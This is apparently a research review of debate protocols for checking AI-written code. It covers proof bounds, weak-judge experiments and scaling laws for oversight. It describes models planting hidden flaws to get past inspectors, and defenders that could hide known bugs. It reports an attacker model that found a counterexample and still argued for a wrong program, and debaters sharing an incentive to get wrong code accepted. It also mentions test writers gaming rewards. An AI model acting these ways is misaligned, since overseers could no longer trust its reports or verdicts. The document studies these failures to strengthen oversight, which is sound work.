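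The attacker never has to work out which answers are false. If the overall claim is false, correcting all the defender's false answers would change the result, so the false answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ, so the attacker draws a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies in each round, so the attacker catches a false claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

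If ρ is 4 and d is 3, each repetition has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the defender, so about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance. If each split has 99 parts, checking the whole argument would take 970,299 judgements.

These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate because they hold for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the attacker's winning strategy depends on the defender's, which makes training harder. Under the newer protocol, an honest defender still has to find an argument with low sensitivity and be able to answer every smaller claim in it.

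Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask for human judgements and can't see how people arrive at them. Even with an honest attacker's help and the full structure of the argument, a judge who wants to be right with probability at least 1 − ε may need (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ human judgements when every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. For 95% reliability, that is 0.9 × ρᵈ.

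### A claim about 1,000 modules

The calculations here are inferred from Li and colleagues' results, since they don't work through a software example. Suppose a program consists of 1,000 modules and the defender claims that all of them are correct. One defective module makes this claim false, so the sensitivity is 1,000. If exactly one module is defective, a random draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it. Reaching a 95% chance of picking it at least once takes 2,995 draws, so checking every module once takes fewer checks.

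With a sensitivity limit of 4, the defender loses as soon as it lists the 1,000 modules and says they are all correct, even if they are. It could stay within the limit by splitting the modules into four groups, each group into four smaller ones, and so on. But it would need five rounds to reach single modules, and the attacker's guaranteed chance of catching a false claim would fall to 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. If the rules allow fewer than five rounds, the defender can't make the claim.

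The defender can make its claim less sensitive by claiming less. In each row of this table, the defender answers that every module is correct, but some of the overall claims could survive a few wrong answers:

| Overall claim | Defective modules needed to make it false | Sensitivity | Draws for a 95% chance of hitting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 modules are correct | 1 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Fewer than 10 are defective | 10 | 100 | 299 |
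| Fewer than 100 are defective | 100 | 10 | 29 |
| More than half are correct | 500 | 2 | 5 |

The draws follow the rule of three and, like random tests, do little to help a judge who is worried about a single security hole.

The protocol also assumes that a person can decide whether the chosen module is correct, and correctness is again a claim about every input. The assumption is reasonable if the module has a proof or so few inputs that the judge can try them all. Otherwise, the attacker may draw the defective module and still miss the bug. Even if all the modules are correct, the program can fail because they don't fit together.

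The lower bound also applies to a judge who can only run the program and look at the outputs. "No input fails" then consists of one claim per input, and every claim must be true. For the absolute-value function, the sensitivity is 2³², and a judge who wants to be right 95% of the time may need about 3.9 billion runs. Dijkstra made much the same point about black boxes, and his solution was to read the program.

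Li and colleagues mention a similar solution for debate, in which protocols can become much more powerful by using the inner workings of whatever supplies the answers. They think this is implausible when the answers come from human judgement, because it would mean reading the code that implements that judgement. But debaters can read a program's code, so this limit doesn't apply to a defender who argues from the program's text.

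### Proofs without an opponent

Debate needs an attacker who is about as capable as the defender and has a reason to object. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that this may not be realistic, and study what a judge can verify with the defender alone. They build on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, but the verifier will very probably reject a false one, whatever the prover does.

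Computer scientists showed decades ago that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. In some later versions, the prover's work is manageable and the verifier can check a long computation with much less effort than repeating it. Such a proof certifies that a particular computation produced a particular output. A defender could use one to show that a program passed a million tests, without the judge rerunning them.

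To certify that no input fails, the computation would have to test every input against a formal specification. That is possible in principle for the absolute-value function, which has 4.3 billion inputs. The faulty version would very probably be rejected, however hard its defender tried and even if no attacker knew about the smallest integer. But for a function of two 32-bit numbers, the prover would still have to do the 585 years of runs. The defender could instead prove that it had run a proof checker on a formal proof, but it would first need that proof.

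The classical methods also require a mathematical description of the whole computation. They don't work if some steps involve asking a person or consulting an outside database. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover proof can work for all computations of this kind. If the output depends on every outside answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

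Chen and colleagues therefore constructed proofs for two special cases. In one, the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same even if a fraction ε of the outside answers is wrong. The verifier needs to check only a random sample. The version with the fewest checks needs a number proportional to 1/ε, but its guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power. If the output stayed the same with 5% of the answers wrong, the verifier would need a small multiple of 20 checks.

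The claim "All 1,000 modules are correct" isn't robust, because changing 0.1% of the answers can make it false. Here 1/ε is more than 1,000, so sampling saves no work. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against mistaken judgements about a module, but one defective module still makes the claim false.

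In the other special case, the outside answers follow a polynomial of low degree, and the verifier needs to look up only one of them. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and other different polynomials of low degree also agree at only a few points, so a check at a random point will almost always show that they are different. The correct and faulty absolute-value functions, however, agree everywhere except at one point.

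A standard method converts any database into such a polynomial by adding many more entries, each calculated from the original ones, so that changing one original entry affects nearly all the others. A table showing whether a program is right on each input could be converted the same way, but somebody would first have to test every input to fill it in.

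## Does the asymmetry favour attackers or let wrong code pass?

The asymmetry can favour attackers, even against an honest defender, because an attacker has to show only one fault and large programs usually have several. But the attacker has to find a fault first, and if it doesn't, the judge may accept a wrong program. Which problem is worse depends on the exact claim being debated, how long the attacker searches, what the judge decides when the attacker finds nothing, and how much harm a false alarm would do.

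### Why attackers might win too easily

Suppose each function in a program has a 99.9% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are correct is about 37% for 1,000 functions (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 0.005% for 10,000. A defender who has to claim that a large program has no bugs will therefore almost always be wrong, and a patient attacker will eventually find some trivial fault and win.

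The attacker deserves to win that debate, but the judge learns very little from the verdict, since an excellent program and a terrible one would both lose. If a developer used such verdicts to train the defender, the defender would receive the same penalty for one harmless bug as for a hundred serious ones. It could avoid the penalty by writing very short programs, but writing better large programs would hardly help.

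Vague specifications and faulty tests give attackers more chances. Elasky and colleagues had language models review all 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks. The models found problems in 646 of them, most often a specification with more than one reasonable reading. One task was to produce a series covering a range of dates, including both the first and the last day. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the official test required nine. An attacker could defeat a program that meets the specification by truthfully saying that it would fail the tests.

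### Why wrong code might pass

Like the absolute-value function, a program can also have a single bug that almost nobody would find. Dong's auditor flagged only 30% of the defective programs that had passed their visible tests, and the judges in Guo and colleagues' study often accepted incomplete patches. An obfuscated argument can contain a mistake that even the debater who made the argument can't find.

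Careful defenders make the attacker's job harder by removing the easy bugs before the debate. This improves the program, but it also makes a failed attack weaker evidence that no bugs remain.

### One program, two claims

Suppose a program has 50 ordinary bugs and one security hole, and one search by the attacker has a 1% chance of finding any particular one of them. If these chances are independent, b searches for any of k faults succeed with probability:

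1 − 0.99ᵏᵇ

Here are two false claims that a defender could make about this program, and the attacker's chance of refuting each:

| Claim | Faults that refute it | 1 search | 10 searches | 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has no bugs | 51 | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| It has no security holes | 1 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |

An attacker with ten searches almost always wins the debate about bugs and usually loses the one about security. Extra searches would help less in practice, because a model tends to miss the same bugs each time.

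If ten searches find no security hole in a program, a judge that accepts by default will approve it, even if the searches missed one. A judge that requires a proof of safety will reject the program, but it will also reject every safe program that has no such proof.

The penalty for false alarms matters when the attacker is unsure. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that a suspicious line contains the bug. If a confirmed objection earns one point and a refuted one loses one, objecting earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. If a refuted objection loses four points, the average is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the attacker should keep quiet, and the judge will never hear about the line.

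### Results for five pairs of models

The experiment by Elasky and colleagues on 976 competitive-programming tasks gives some idea of which problem is larger in practice. They also used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test in which a model infers a rule from example pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

The same model served as defender and attacker. In the comparison, called consultancy, the judge hears only the defender. Macro-F1 is the score that gives correct and wrong answers equal weight.

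| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3% | 8.3% |
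| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% | 18.5% |

The last two columns are shares of all tasks. For the three pairs that benefited, debate reduced wrong acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct answers. For the other two, the change in macro-F1 could be due to chance, but the samples were too small to rule out a gain of three to five points.

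About 26% of the programs by the larger Qwen model were wrong. Even with this pair, which did best on code, the judge accepted roughly 61% of the wrong programs in consultancy and 33% in debate.

With all five pairs, the judge in a debate made more errors by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting correct ones. However, the programs were short and about two-thirds to three-quarters of them were correct, so the argument about large programs hardly applied. The rules for code also favoured the defender, because the judge was told to lean towards "correct" when in doubt and to reject a program only if it could name an input on which the program fails.

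Elasky and colleagues later removed these two instructions, along with two others that told the judge to check the code itself and to distrust the defender. The Qwen judge then did better in consultancy, and the benefit of debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The gpt-oss judge did worse in every format, partly because it produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read. Because all four instructions were removed together, the results don't isolate the effect of the default verdict.

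Debate also helped a stronger judge less. When the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model judged debates between copies of itself, the benefit fell to 3.3 points with the original instructions and to 1.9, which could be chance, with the shorter ones. The score for debate barely moved in either case. The benefit shrank because the stronger judge was better at spotting wrong programs without an attacker.

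### What the attackers missed

The attackers often agreed with wrong answers. The paper's appendices give these cases as shares of all tasks, from which one can work out the detection and false alarm rates:

| Attacker | Task | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of approved answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 73% | 5% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 47% | 4% | 21% |
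| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 63% | 16% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 78% | 1% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 49% | 3% | 26% |

The detection rates for code are higher than in Dong's study, probably because these programs didn't have to pass any tests first. Still, gpt-oss approved more than half of the wrong programs it was given.

The detection rate alone doesn't explain where debate helped. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about as many wrong answers as gpt-oss did, yet its judge benefited. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps only if the attacker recognises wrong answers better than the unaided judge does and the judge checks what the attacker says. This is only a plausible hypothesis, because it rests on five pairs. Both conditions failed for the two pairs that didn't benefit, so we can't tell from the data whether meeting one would be enough.

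Claude Opus read transcripts and labelled the reasoning to find what went wrong. Attackers who approved a wrong answer had nearly always accepted the defender's view of the problem and checked the answer only within that view. False objections to correct programs usually came from mistakes in tracing the code by hand. In one case the attacker forgot a line that reduced a counter, concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3, and repeated the mistake after the defender pointed it out.

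According to the labels, when an attacker took part, the Qwen3.5-35B judge worked through the problem itself in 98% of the cases it got right. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of the cases it got right in consultancy but only 31% in debate. When it accepted a wrong program, it nearly always repeated the debaters' claims without checking them.

In a later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write that the better judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the attacker's opinion much of the time. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the attacker was right and only 0.466 when the attacker was wrong. For gpt-oss, the figures were 0.903 and 0.564. The 98% figure doesn't contradict this, because it covers only correct verdicts and no human checked the labels. Some of the drop must also come from the problems themselves, since those that mislead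 the attacker are likely to be hard for the judge too.

### The tree that could not exist

In one debate, a counterexample almost got lost. Given a number of nodes n and a target s, the program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if no such tree exists. In a tree, every node except the root has one parent, and a node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it.

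The total of the subtree sizes is smallest when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one, so the total is 2n − 1. But the defender's program rejected only targets below n or above the maximum, so for three nodes it accepted the targets 3 and 4, although the smallest possible total is 5.

Without a debate, the judge checked the three examples in the problem and one easy case with two nodes, then accepted the program. In the debate, the attacker checked five inputs and also approved the program, although one of the inputs was a counterexample. With two nodes the total is always 3, so for a target of 2 the program should print "No", but it prints "Yes". The attacker had written down "Yes" as the expected answer, so it recorded a pass.

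While preparing its first speech, the attacker worked out the bound 2n − 1 and noticed the mistake. But its instructions were to "Always represent your position as correct", and the rules did not allow it to change sides, so it defended the program.

The defender then dismissed "extreme edge cases" such as two nodes with a target of 2, which the attacker hadn't mentioned in its finished speech. The defender could apparently read the attacker's reasoning, and perhaps the judge could too. Either way, the judge used the same bound, tried three nodes with a target of 3, and found that the program printed "Yes" and a tree with a total of 5. The judge ruled that both debaters were wrong.

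In their summary of this debate, Elasky and colleagues say that the attacker argued from the bound and the judge checked it, but in the transcript the attacker found the bound and then argued for the program anyway. The judge reached the right verdict, but a rule that let the attacker change its mind would have given the judge a counterexample to run.

Their example of a bad judge is also more complicated than the summary suggests. An attacker correctly said that a program was wrong, but gave the input 0 as a counterexample. The judge replied that the program handles 0 separately, and accepted the program. According to the summary, the judge made up the code that handles 0, but that code is in the transcript. The judge correctly rejected the counterexample but missed a bug elsewhere in the program.

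### Was it really a debate?

Julian Michael, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, raised two objections in a comment on Elasky and colleagues' post. One was that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject about equally often. If half the programs are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it accepts half of them, but only about 0.40 when it accepts 90%. A judge that hears only the defender tends to accept more programs, so debate could score higher without making the judge better at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

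In their reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges would score if they accepted programs as often as the real ones did. For the larger Qwen pair, the result was 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. This bias therefore accounts for about one of the 14 points. They also used Youden's J, which is zero for any judge that guesses:

J = share of correct programs accepted − share of wrong programs accepted

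J, calculated from the published error rates, rises from about 0.34 in consultancy to 0.62 in debate for this pair. Plain accuracy rose by 7.6 points on code and by almost 11 on the puzzles. So debate does help, but on code the gain in plain accuracy is only about half the gain in macro-F1.

Michael's other objection was that this was not an adversarial debate and sounded more like "a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they planned to train models under both cooperative and zero-sum rules. This objection seems the more serious one, because the experiment shows that a second opinion can help a weak judge but doesn't show what happens when the attacker cares only about winning, or when the defender knows about a bug and hides it.

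The results without rebuttals support the same conclusion. For the larger Qwen pair, debate scored 0.833 in full and 0.846 when the judge saw only the program and the attacker's opening assessment, so the back-and-forth brought no measurable improvement.

### Earlier experiments

Elasky and Nakasako published worse results in February 2026. They compared debate with consultancy under 16 conditions, and debate did worse in 11, the same in four and better in one. In one version, two models each wrote a program and argued for it. The judge, GPT-5-nano, accepted 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, 39% when the two models argued without responding to each other, and 30% when it saw only the programs. Elasky and Nakasako think two confident debaters answering each other's objections gave the judge the impression that one of them must be right.

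The later paper instead points to faulty tests in BigCodeBench, the source of the coding tasks. If a test wrongly fails a correct program, a judge that accepts the program appears to have been fooled. Faulty tests probably explain some of the 90%, but the 39% and the 30% came from the same benchmark.

Researchers at New York University had earlier tried debates about code with human judges who couldn't program. The judges saw a function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was right. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots with five judges each. On easy questions, the models argued so badly for wrong answers that judges saw through the arguments even without an opponent, and on harder questions both sides made too many mistakes. Each debate also concerned a single run of the function, so nobody had to find an input.

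Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In the one set that involved code, each question gave a school maths problem and two short Python programs, only one of which produced the right number. Across all nine sets, judges did better with debate than with a consultant who had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, they did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

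Some of those failures happened after an attacker had found the flaw. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them, and the losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw. A judge that can run a counterexample avoids this problem. The models in the study are also long outdated.

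### When the author is stronger than the inspector

An attacker may also face a defender that is much more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with several games, including debate and a search for planted flaws in code. They rated the models with Elo scores, which come from chess. The probability that a player with rating A beats one with rating B is:

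1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one game in eleven.

In the code game, an author hid a flaw in a Python program written for a competition problem. To win, the author needed a program that passed the original tests, gave a wrong output on an input the author chose, and didn't look suspicious to an inspector. The inspector only had to flag the program, without naming the input.

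Inspectors had the advantage at first. Even the strongest authors won no more than about half of their games against the weakest inspectors. But authors improved faster than inspectors as the models became more capable, because stronger authors were more likely to produce a working flaw, one that passed the tests and failed on the chosen input. They were no better at getting a working flaw past the inspector.

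In debate, the judges improved with general ability, while the debaters' success at misleading them stayed about the same. The debates covered general knowledge, reading and logic, not code.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest model were 400 points ahead of the first overseer. They allowed a chain of models, in which each one checks a slightly stronger one and every check has to succeed. They estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for planted flaws. A judge that picks a side at random wins half its debates, so 51.7% is hardly better than chance. Because a random guess almost never wins the other games, the two figures don't show that debate is five times safer.

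The planted flaws were simple, and many would have been obvious to a human reader. Both sides have also improved greatly since 2025, so the trends are more useful than the percentages. Greater capability helped the author more than the inspector, which is discouraging for debates about code.

### What to reward an attacker for

A designer can influence this through the attacker's rewards. The table compares four reward rules, assuming that the judge's verdict is always right. The last column shows how high the attacker's estimated probability that the program is wrong must be before objecting is the better choice.

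| Rule | Agrees, program correct | Agrees, program wrong | Objects, program correct | Objects, program wrong | Objects if the chance of a bug is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must object | Not allowed | Not allowed | −1 | +1 | 0% |
| Free to agree, equal stakes | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 50% |
| Free to agree, no prize for agreeing | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 33% |
| Heavy penalty for refuted objections | 0 | 0 | −4 | +1 | 80% |

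If the attacker must object whether or not the program has a bug, the judge can learn only from the content of the objection. Kenton and colleagues used a rule like this in some of their debates, where one model chose an answer and its opponent had to argue for the other. Compared with hearing the first model alone, judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting its right ones.

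Elasky and colleagues let their attackers agree or object. Their prompts match the second rule, under which the attacker wins if its assessment is correct, whichever it chooses. An objection therefore still carries information, and their judges rejected few correct programs. The danger is that a judge may accept a wrong program by mistake. A defender and an attacker who both called it correct would then both be rewarded, so they share an interest in getting it accepted.

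Elasky and colleagues propose the third rule for training. Debaters who agree gain nothing, and if they agree on a wrong answer, they both lose. The attacker should therefore object whenever it estimates that the chance of a bug is above one in three. This should catch more bugs than the second rule but also raise more false alarms. Although the rule removes the reward for agreeing, two debaters who agree still do better if the judge believes them.

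Nobody knows yet how these rules would work in training. Elasky and Nakasako wrote in February 2026 that no published work had used reinforcement learning with a weak judge to train language models to debate. As a rough substitute, they had each debater write four speeches and used the one with the highest score. In debates with a single defender, this helped debate about nine or ten points more than consultancy on grid puzzles, but on code it helped consultancy about two points more. However, real training might lead a debater to repair a program, which choosing a better speech can't do.

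A developer who trains one model to write code and another to write tests has to make similar choices. If the test writer earns a point whenever a program fails a test, it can win by writing tests that expect wrong answers. The developer can prevent this by counting only tests that a trusted solution passes, but a debate is most useful when nobody has one.

The fourth rule suits debates where the attacker can run the program and the specification is clear. The attacker can then test its counterexample before submitting it and be nearly certain of winning, so the penalty mainly discourages guesses. If the attacker can't run the program, or the specification is vague, the penalty will also suppress many correct objections.
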